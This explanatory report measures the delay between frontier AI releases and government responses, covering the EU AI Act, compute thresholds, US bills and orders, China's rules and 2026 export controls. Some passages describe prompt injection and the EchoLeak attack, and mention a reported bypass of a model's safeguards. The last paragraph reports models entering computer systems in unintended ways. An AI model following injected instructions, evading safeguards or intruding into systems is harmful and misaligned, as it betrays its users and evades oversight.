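# Measuring the lag between frontier AI model releases and governance responses

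## Model releases, lawmaking stages and compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, about 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The lag is 29 months if measured to August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 began to apply, and minus 23 months if measured to the European Commission's first draft of April 2021.

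Governance lag is the response date minus the trigger date. The trigger date is the date of the model event that starts the count, usually a public release, and the response date is the date of the legal event that ends it. The lag is positive if the model came first and negative if the rule did. A rule can come first either because its drafters anticipated the model or because they were regulating something else and the rule later applied to the model, so a negative lag does not prove foresight. The Commission's 2021 draft preceded GPT-4 by almost two years, but it had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added one during the negotiations.

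When a governance response has not happened yet, only its minimum lag is known. For example, if a government wants a rule for the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, and the rule is still not in force on 5 December, the lag is at least 93 days. Leaving such cases out of an average removes the slowest responses and makes governments look faster than they are.

### From proposal to enforcement

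An ordinary law passes through seven stages, and the lag from a model's release can be measured to any of them. The first is the proposal, which in the EU comes from the Commission. Negotiators then reach a political agreement, which settles the substance but has no legal force. The third stage is enactment, meaning final adoption or signature.

The steps between agreement on a law and its enactment are usually a formality, but they can fail. After negotiators struck a provisional deal on the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, Parliament's rules still allowed a political group to ask for a vote on amendments in place of the deal. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, was then to approve that position, and the act would take Parliament's wording, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation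 of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that in California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models, so a count that stopped at the legislature's vote would include a response that never became law.

A law enters into force on the day it becomes part of the legal order. The European Parliament (2024) dates the AI Act's publication to 12 July 2024 and its entry into force to the following month, but the Act's main duties did not yet bind anyone on that day. Duties bind from their date of application, and one law can have several such dates. Eight of the Act's prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and a ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, follows in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. An authority may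 still lack the power to punish a breach after a duty applies. For general-purpose models, the Commission's power to fine began a year after the duties did. The last stage is the first enforcement act, when an authority uses its power, which may happen long afterwards or never. People use "enforcement" for both the start of the power and its first use, which can be years apart.

An executive order skips the early stages of lawmaking. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, 230 days after GPT-4's release. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as proposed that same day in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development*. The order told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which companies had to report on their models, and it supplied an interim definition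 that applied until the department did so. But an executive order is also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025 without a vote in Congress. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, legislation has more points at which opponents can block it and is harder to update than agency rules, but it has more democratic legitimacy and survives more kinds of legal challenge.

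Voluntary commitments skip nearly all the stages of lawmaking. OpenAI (2024) had signed agreements with the American and British AI Safety Institutes, two government testing bodies, before it released o1-preview in September 2024, and it gave both institutes early access to a research version of the model. The lag, counted from the release, is therefore negative. However, no law entered into force, and neither institute gained the power to penalise the company. The Commission's AI Pact similarly invites companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations voluntarily while the Act is being phased in. Because pacts are much weaker than statutes, comparing their lags directly will make a government that relies on pacts look fast.

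### The marker models

The trigger dates are the release dates of seven models. Each model brought existing technology to a new audience, was trained in a new way, or, according to its developer, could do something earlier models could not. Five of the seven are OpenAI's, and the list omits some leading models, such as Google's Gemini series.

- ChatGPT, 30 November 2022, the date in HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The novelty was the format, a free chatbot that anyone could question in ordinary language. The GPT-3.5 series beneath it had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI (2022).
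- GPT-4, 14 March 2023, as reported that day by Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*. The model could take images as well as text as input, and OpenAI's *GPT-4* put its score on a simulated bar exam around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom 10%.
- o1-preview, 12 September 2024. This was OpenAI's first reasoning model, one trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI reported 83% for its reasoning model and 13% for the older GPT-4o. The intermediate steps stay hidden from users, as Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, pointed out.
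- DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese company, reported performance on a par with o1 and published the model under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell it. That was 130 days after o1-preview.
- GPT-5, 7 August 2025. A single system decides whether a question needs a quick answer or longer reasoning, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) opened it to all users, including those who pay nothing.
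- Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented a model able to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic gave access to its launch partners and to over 40 other organisations and planned no general release, so this marker has an announcement date and no date of public release.
- GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at its own "critical" threshold for cyber capability, and it came out of the company's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips. Selected organisations had access first and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

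The markers span 45 months, an average of one every seven and a half months. The AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out while lawmakers were still negotiating it.

### Training compute

Both the AI Act and the American order identify the most advanced models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division (leo1oel, 2026, *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*). The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the American one is 10^26.

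A FLOP total measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s or FLOPS) measures how fast a machine performs it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 chips would take a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs need more chips or more time because they do not keep chips at their rated speed.

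Policy texts confuse total computation with computing speed. A question in CEDPO's *How General Purpose AI Models are regulated under the AI Act*, a guide by European data protection organisations, gives the EU threshold as "10^25 FLOPS". Read literally as a speed, that would require about 32 billion A100 chips running at once. The EU's February 2024 draft, reproduced in *Classification of general purpose AI models* (2024), added the ambiguous abbreviation "FLOPs". The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, uses only "floating point operations" and calls the quantity a "cumulative amount of computation". The confusion is understandable because Executive Order 14110 used both measures. It set a threshold in total operations for models and one in operations per second for large computing clusters, which had a separate reporting duty.

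Outsiders can often estimate the total. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, the rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error.

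Falcon-180B, which anyone can download, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute was C ≈ 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists the same figure and puts it at roughly a fifth of GPT-4's. Falcon would fall below both legal thresholds, while GPT-4, at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would fall between them. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has never published its own.

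The formula covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's preamble, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would leave these out, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to pre-training compute and that measuring compute again for every modified version would burden a great many companies. That was a reasonable position in May 2024. But o1-preview came out four months later, and in January 2025 DeepSeek listed large-scale reinforcement learning after pre-training among R1's technical highlights, so for reasoning models, it is no longer safe to assume that later training adds so little compute.

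Lawmakers settled on compute, which describes how a developer made a model rather than what the model can do. The EU's reason, given in *Recital 111*, is that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after it is on the market, while compute is "one of the relevant approximations" available earlier. A developer can estimate compute from the planned design and the amount of data before training starts, and so knows in advance whether duties will apply. A regulator that had to wait for test results could not, for instance, require a company to guard against theft of the model during training.

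Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer who cuts it to stay under a threshold will get a weaker model if it uses the same methods. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model or its data. Cost also rises with compute, so a threshold keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate hardware costs of about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a chip rental price they call rather optimistic.

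They also acknowledge that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", because it correlates only loosely with a model's prediction error, the error only loosely with its capabilities, and the capabilities only loosely with risk. They would therefore use a threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and leave the choice of safety measures to later tests. Thresholds also need updating. In comments on a draft Californian report, LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that a law may otherwise soon stop covering the systems that policymakers had in mind.

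A compute threshold can cover a model that nobody has trained yet. The lag for such a model is negative because the law predates it, even if the threshold no longer picks out the right models by the time it appears. People draw different conclusions from the same dates. Some hold that governance is falling behind, because new models arrive faster than legislatures can pass laws and legal duties take effect only after the technology has advanced. Others reply that governments responded quickly, citing a US executive order issued within eight months of GPT-4's release and testing agreements in place before o1-preview came out. Still others think time since release is the wrong measure, because a rule is useful only if it fits the models in use when it applies.

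## The case that governance is falling behind

The argument is that the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. By the time a rule takes effect, companies are selling a later generation of models than the one that prompted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, makes much the same argument.

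The EU's AI Act is the obvious example. The EU "scrambled to modify" its draft in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The chapter lawmakers added began to apply to companies in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra came out a month later.

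If a law's duties first apply L months after the release of the model that prompted it, and a new generation arrives every g months, roughly L/g generations pass in between. For GPT-4 and the AI Act, L is 29 months. The marker models arrived every seven and a half months on average, so the formula gives almost four generations. The actual count is lower, because only o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 came out between GPT-4 and August 2025, when the duties began and GPT-5 arrived. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a generation, but the argument holds if at least one passes.

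The argument also requires that the newer models differ in a way that matters to the rule. A law against selling unsafe toys does not go out of date whenever a new toy appears. Bengio and colleagues give one example of such a difference: developers can now improve a model by using more inference compute, the computation it uses to produce answers, and thresholds based on training compute do not count this.

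Legislating faster would not solve the problem, because evidence about risks also takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. The strongest version of the case rests on the delay in evidence, since even a willing and competent legislature would be working from evidence about older models.

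Most of the European specialists who answered one small survey expected governments to keep falling behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey with several rounds designed to draw out disagreements among experts. Of the 203 people invited, 22 answered the first round in April and May 2024. Eighteen thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps, and none thought it unlikely.

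This is a small panel's forecast, and only two of the first-round respondents came from industry. It also predates the first reasoning models. The written comments are more divided than the numbers. One respondent thought that democracies decide slowly because they have to consult every group in society. Another called the idea that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", arguing that laws such as the AI Act set out values that new technology must conform to.

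In the second round, the researchers asked the panel what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changed. The panel ranked adequate resources for the enforcing authorities first, well ahead of a technology-neutral definition of AI. If the panel is right, a law can fall behind after enactment because enforcers lack staff and money, and faster drafting would not solve that problem.

### How long a law takes

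More sources comment on the pace of lawmaking than measure it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes MIT researchers, found that several of the federal documents it examined took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days. The paper contrasts such delays with the gap of under 100 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. At that pace, a developer could release six updates in the time the slowest document took to be enacted.

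The 664-day figure is for a provision in a flood-forecasting law. The provision concerns a hydrology research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research priority. The other two examples are an AI training programme for government purchasing officials, at 445 days, and a section of an anti-trafficking law, at 435. None of these was a response to a frontier model, so their slow passage is weak evidence of how quickly Congress can respond to one.

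The 664-day figure also covers only the time from proposal to enactment. It leaves out the time between a model's release and the first draft, and between enactment and application, so the actual governance lag could be much longer. It could also be shorter, because Hung and colleagues pick out long cases and give no average.

The study mainly examined which risks and sectors federal documents address, and lawmaking time was a side issue. It used 684 proposed and enacted documents from the AGORA archive whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored how thoroughly each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors, and the researchers compared the scores with ratings from 272 experts.

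The results on coverage support the pessimistic view better than the 664-day figure does. Only nine of the 684 documents mention the risks that arise when AI agents interact, and only one of those nine describes governance measures in any detail. Yet the experts rated several sectors as highly vulnerable to these risks. This is consistent with lawmakers still writing about the problems of earlier systems, but it does not prove that they were, because Hung and colleagues also found little attention to older subjects, such as the environmental harm that AI causes.

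AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about AI, which affects every conclusion of this kind. Finance, for instance, appears in only 93 of the 684 documents, though it is one of the most heavily regulated sectors. A bank that uses a new model to decide on loans still has to follow lending law, and because that law predates the model, its lag is negative. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the gap and warn against treating thin coverage as proof that a sector lacks protection. They add that general rules may not deal with everything AI brings to finance and healthcare, such as decisions nobody can explain.

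### Bills in Congress and the states

Other evidence concerns proposed laws that are never enacted. *Position: Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers US federal AI bills introduced from 2017 to 2025 and reports that only 4.23% of them reached any "terminal outcome".

The definition appears in a poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin for an earlier version of the work, *From Proposals to Enactment*. They collected 150 bills from the official website of Congress, up to August 2025, and calculated what they call an action rate:

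action rate = (bills passed + bills declined) / bills proposed

A bill that Congress votes down therefore raises the rate as much as one that it passes, and 4.23% is not a success rate. The poster sorts the bills by how far they got:

| Where the bill ended up | Bills |
|---|---|
| No action after introduction | 26 |
| Stalled in committee | 89 |
| Left on a chamber's calendar without a vote | 13 |
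| Expired without action | 14 |
| Declined | 1 |
| Passed | 3 |

The headline figure of 4.23% does not match these numbers. Four outcomes among 150 bills is 2.7%, while 4.23% of 150 would be 6.3 bills. The rows also add up to 146, which leaves four bills unaccounted for. The discrepancy does not weaken the paper's argument, since the lower rate would support it more strongly, but 4.23% should not be quoted as a precise measurement.

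The choice of what counts as a final outcome matters more. Bills still pending at the end of a two-year Congress lapse automatically. *AI Watermarking* (2026), an analysis of legislation on labelling AI-generated content, treats lapsed bills as rejected. By that standard, every federal AI bill introduced between 2017 and 2024 has reached a final outcome, usually rejection. The bills from 2025 were at most eight months old when data collection stopped, and Congress could still have passed them, so counting them as failures treats pending bills as finished.

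Even a correct percentage would need a baseline. Khan and colleagues provide one, an action rate of 6.25% for bills on all subjects. In a set of 150, the difference between 6.25% and 4.23% is three bills. Most bills on any subject fail, and members of Congress introduce many of them to take a position or draw attention to an issue, with little expectation of a vote. A low action rate for AI bills therefore mostly reflects how Congress handles bills in general.

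The number of laws is better evidence than the rate. Three bills passed in more than eight years, and none was on AI safety. Almost a year later the list was hardly longer. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers only selected topics, listed one enacted law in June 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. That law covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. However, counts of AI bills can miss AI provisions in laws about other subjects, such as the flood-forecasting law.

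*Position* attributes stalled bills mainly to committees that set them aside, the difficulty of coordinating many sponsors, and legislators' lack of expertise. The evidence on sponsors comes from a regression in the earlier version, which tested 12 characteristics of a bill as predictors of stalling. Bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall, with a p-value of 0.027, and no other predictor was statistically significant. This result is fragile because a standard correction for 12 tests requires a p-value below about 0.004, and the poster does not make clear whether 0.027 is the figure before or after correction.

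The explanation about committees is more convincing, but it doesn't quite fit the idea of a lag. As the poster points out, leaders who dislike a bill can kill it by doing nothing. When that happens, Congress fails to respond to a model because its leaders chose not to, rather than because it was too slow. CSIS describes a similar choice by the federal government, which has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worries about overregulation. Counting the days since a model's release doesn't distinguish refusals from delays, although only delays would get shorter if Congress worked faster.

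Khan and colleagues propose, among other remedies, legislating before the need arises, with rules that take effect automatically once AI crosses a specified risk threshold. Existing compute thresholds work in much the same way.

State legislatures have been much more active. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that states had enacted one AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a vote by the full chamber, and agreement between the parties was the main factor in which bills then became law. In 2025, governors signed 219 (21%) of the 1,065 AI bills active in the states, according to Consumer Federation of America (2025) figures from a Vanderbilt University database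 last updated that August.

The picture of a stalled legislature thus fits Congress much better than the United States as a whole. But these totals include AI laws of every kind, and a state can pass a dozen laws on deepfakes and chatbots without regulating the training of frontier models. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a LessWrong post, identifies the underlying problem: there is no agreed definition of adequate governance, and the main indices count laws and policies without measuring what they achieve. Without an agreed definition, claims that the gap is widening will be hard to confirm or refute.

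### The Governance Lag Index

Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, a working paper, proposes a single number for the delay. The count starts from a failure mode, meaning a particular way in which AI systems go wrong, and uses four dates:

- T_doc, when researchers first document the failure in a peer-reviewed publication or a standard vulnerability database
- T_framework, when a body publishes a non-binding framework or guideline that specifically addresses it
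- T_enact, when a legislature enacts a law governing the technology
- T_enforce, when a regulator is able to enforce the law, for example by imposing fines or halting deployment

The index adds up the three intervals between them:

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

T_framework appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does T_enact. Both cancel, which leaves

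GLI = T_enforce − T_doc

The two middle dates therefore have no effect on the total. Suppose researchers document a flaw in month 0 and two countries can both enforce a law against it from month 40. The first country published guidance in month 2 and passed its law in month 38, while the second published guidance in month 30 and passed its law in month 32. Both score 40, although the first had guidance 28 months earlier and the second passed its law six months earlier. The intervals would be informative if Wedd reported them separately, because they show how long each stage took.

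Wedd's main example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. Wedd dates the first documentation of the attack to September 2022 and found that, by March 2026, no jurisdiction had enacted and enforced a statute specifically requiring developers to protect against it before deployment. The lag was therefore more than 40 months and had not yet ended. It may be longer, since companies often discover flaws before anyone publishes them. Wedd compares this with about four and a half months between the Boeing 737 MAX's first fatal crash and its worldwide grounding, and about four months for the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The paper concludes that the lag for AI significantly exceeds its historical precedents.

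The comparison does not follow the paper's own formula. For the older industries, Wedd counts from the accident or crisis instead of from T_doc. The Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, and the table gives July 1979 for the reactor shutdown and October 1979 for the report that serves as documentation. The lag to the shutdown is therefore four months from the accident but minus three months from the report. For AI, the count starts when researchers describe a weakness. A closer equivalent to an accident would be EchoLeak, which Wedd dates to January 2025 and describes as the first attack of its kind on a product in use that needed no action from the victim. Counting from EchoLeak to March 2026 gives 14 months.

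The end points differ even more. An aviation regulator can order one type of plane grounded under powers it already has. The AI count ends only when a regulator is enforcing a new statute on one technical flaw. The closest equivalent to a grounding would be a regulator acting against an AI product under existing law, as Italy did over ChatGPT. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* puts that response at around 120 days.

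Wedd's table also contains two cases in which the response was a new law, and they make better comparisons. An American drug-safety law came about seven years after the first worrying trial data on the painkiller Vioxx. The Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading, came 82 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Prompt injection will match that second delay if there is still no enforced statute in July 2029. That may well happen, but 40 months was not an exceptional delay by that standard.

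Wedd also argues that a law that takes 24 months to pass will probably regulate an obsolete architecture. Prompt injection is a poor example of this because the flaw has persisted. Researchers first described it in a GPT-3-era model, and Wedd cites tests from February 2026 in which models still had trouble identifying which instructions to obey. If a legislature had started drafting a law in 2022 and taken three years to pass it, the flaw would still have been there to regulate.

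## The case that governments responded quickly

A statute can plausibly take three years, but regulators and presidents can also respond to a new model under powers they already hold. Italy's data protection authority did this with ChatGPT, and several regulators and presidents acted within months.

People who think governments responded quickly argue that governments take only weeks or months once they decide to act. They also argue that slow cases mostly reflect unwillingness or disagreement, and that the same governments could have moved faster if they had wanted the rule.

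The second claim becomes circular if every slow response counts as proof that a government had not yet made up its mind, because nothing could then refute it. It needs separate evidence that somebody made a choice, such as a veto, a revocation or a finished draft that a president declined to sign. American policy since 2023 has examples of each.

### China's generative AI measures

On 11 April 2023, four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI and gave the public until 10 May to comment. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 13 July. The measures took effect on 15 August, 154 days after GPT-4's release and 258 days after ChatGPT's. The EU's duties for general-purpose models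 began to apply almost two years later.

The measures apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for what their systems generate. They must use lawfully obtained training data, label synthetic images and video, stop and report illegal content, and ensure that output upholds "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the CAC. These duties affected products almost at once. Baidu had shown its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after regulators cleared it.

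The CAC and the other agencies also made large concessions to industry in the 93 days between the April draft and the July text. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced banned content, and set its own fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The July text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy, drops the three-month limit, and leaves penalties mostly to existing laws.

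Earlier rules made this pace possible. China had regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, so the filing system that chatbot providers had to use already existed. Its rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other machine-generated media) are dated 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, so the lag from ChatGPT's release to those rules is negative.

However, the measures are narrow. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public, and they do not regulate the training of frontier models or require tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so in practice the measures impose no duties on the company whose model releases are the starting point for measuring the lag.

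A second objection is that China can move fast because its regulators face no opposition party and little risk of losing in court. That is surely part of the explanation, but the type of instrument also matters. China finished a set of agency rules in about four months. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but no such law had passed by the end of 2025, two and a half years later.

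### Executive Order 14110

The Biden administration first responded to the new models with voluntary safety commitments, which seven companies made on 21 July 2023, 129 days after GPT-4's release. The executive order followed on 30 October, 230 days after the release.

The executive order mostly instructed federal agencies, so AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classes it as applying mainly to government. The order's main requirement for developers was to report on their largest models, and the Department of Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose it. Companies were to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from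 industry for national defence. The requirement applied only to models above the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Agencies met many of the order's deadlines. On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every 90-day task and that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers. The order gave the government's standards institute, NIST, 270 days to write guidance on the risks of generative AI, and NIST published it on the last day, 26 July 2024.

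A permanent reporting rule took longer because it had to go through ordinary rulemaking, with a published draft and a comment period. Commerce first ran a pilot survey, then published a proposed regulation on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order. The regulation would have required quarterly reports, but Commerce never finalized it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it, and critics of fast instruments often cite this case. The order was also fairly mild. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, describes it as a light-touch approach that required companies to share safety test results but otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments.

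Defenders of the government's record answer that repealing the order was a political decision, not a delay. Republicans promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, and Trump carried it out after winning the election. The defenders are right about the lag, because the order came 230 days after GPT-4's release and its repeal in 2025 does not change that interval.

But the 230 days it took to issue the first order don't show how long it lasted. It was revoked after 448 days, and another 498 days passed before a new executive order dealt with government access to frontier models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle, though the new review was voluntary, unlike the old mandatory reporting duty. For instruments of this kind, the lag should be reported together with how long the instrument lasted.

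### The American response to Claude Mythos Preview

The third case began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and chose to restrict access to it, though no American law required this. The administration had favoured deregulation until then. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls someone from the national security world telling him, "No one cared about AI until Mythos."

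The government first extended its testing agreements to more companies. By early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to share early versions of their models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CSIS notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The extension took about a month, but the companies joined voluntarily.

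#### The June order

The White House nearly adopted a more formal process in May. It invited the heads of the leading companies to the signing of an order on 21 May, but President Trump postponed the ceremony after last-minute phone calls. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the draft had already disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, less than two weeks after the postponement, as *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported. The signing came 56 days after the Mythos announcement.

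The episode is good evidence for the view that governments are slow by choice. Officials had a text ready and guests on the way, but the president held it back because he had doubts about the policy. The main change shortened the time the government would have with a new model before other trusted partners received it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30. But the disagreement delayed the order by only 12 days, so it is not evidence that disagreement also explains delays of several years.

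The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set deadlines only for government. The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Within 60 days, by 1 August, they were to create a classified test of models' hacking ability, set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government early access. The order also rules out using this part of it to create a mandatory licence for releasing models.

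Agencies seem to have finished the framework roughly on time. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) reports that the White House reviewed it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The government kept the text confidential, and on 9 September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. While the text stays secret, outsiders can check whether the government met its deadline but not whether the framework is any good.

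#### The export directive

The fastest response was also the most forceful. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

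The directive came three days after the release of the models it named and 66 days after the release of Mythos Preview, which it did not cover. The three-day lag may overstate how quickly officials absorbed something new. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had tested Fable's safeguards with the government in the weeks before launch. Anthropic understood the new information to be a report that someone had found a way around those safeguards.

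Commerce could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, a tool for telling one company, in private, that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials do not have to publish a draft, invite comments or hold a vote first. However, the law behind the letter was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the problem in steps:

- One of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The directive covered foreign nationals of every country.
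- The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology, but Commerce still had to show that using a model counts as exporting it.
- Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Someone who uses a chatbot receives answers and never sees the model's code or weights, the numbers it learned in training.

Commerce would probably point to distillation, the practice of asking a model a vast number of questions and training a rival on the answers. The essay argues against this by comparison with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The export rules on releases to foreigners exclude object code, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release. Mayer Brown's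 *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had itself advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill to let Commerce control remote access was still pending in Congress.

Commerce might also have been wrong about the danger. According to Anthropic, the bypass amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and other companies' models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so. But it also supports giving government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and it complained that a private letter with no technical explanation did not meet that standard.

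The directive lasted 18 days. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, and three days later Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments before Commerce lifted the controls.

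The government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to the broadcaster DW. OpenAI did so on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in place, although no rule required it to. A company that has just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market may not feel free to refuse such a request, so the directive probably made the voluntary framework more effective than its text suggests.

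#### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, 175 days after the Mythos announcement, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to for frontier models: internal controls during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest.

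The accord creates no legal duty, though the president called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Mythos was also only one of the accord's causes. The companies promised to stop their models from entering computer systems in unintended ways after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra 26 days before the signing.

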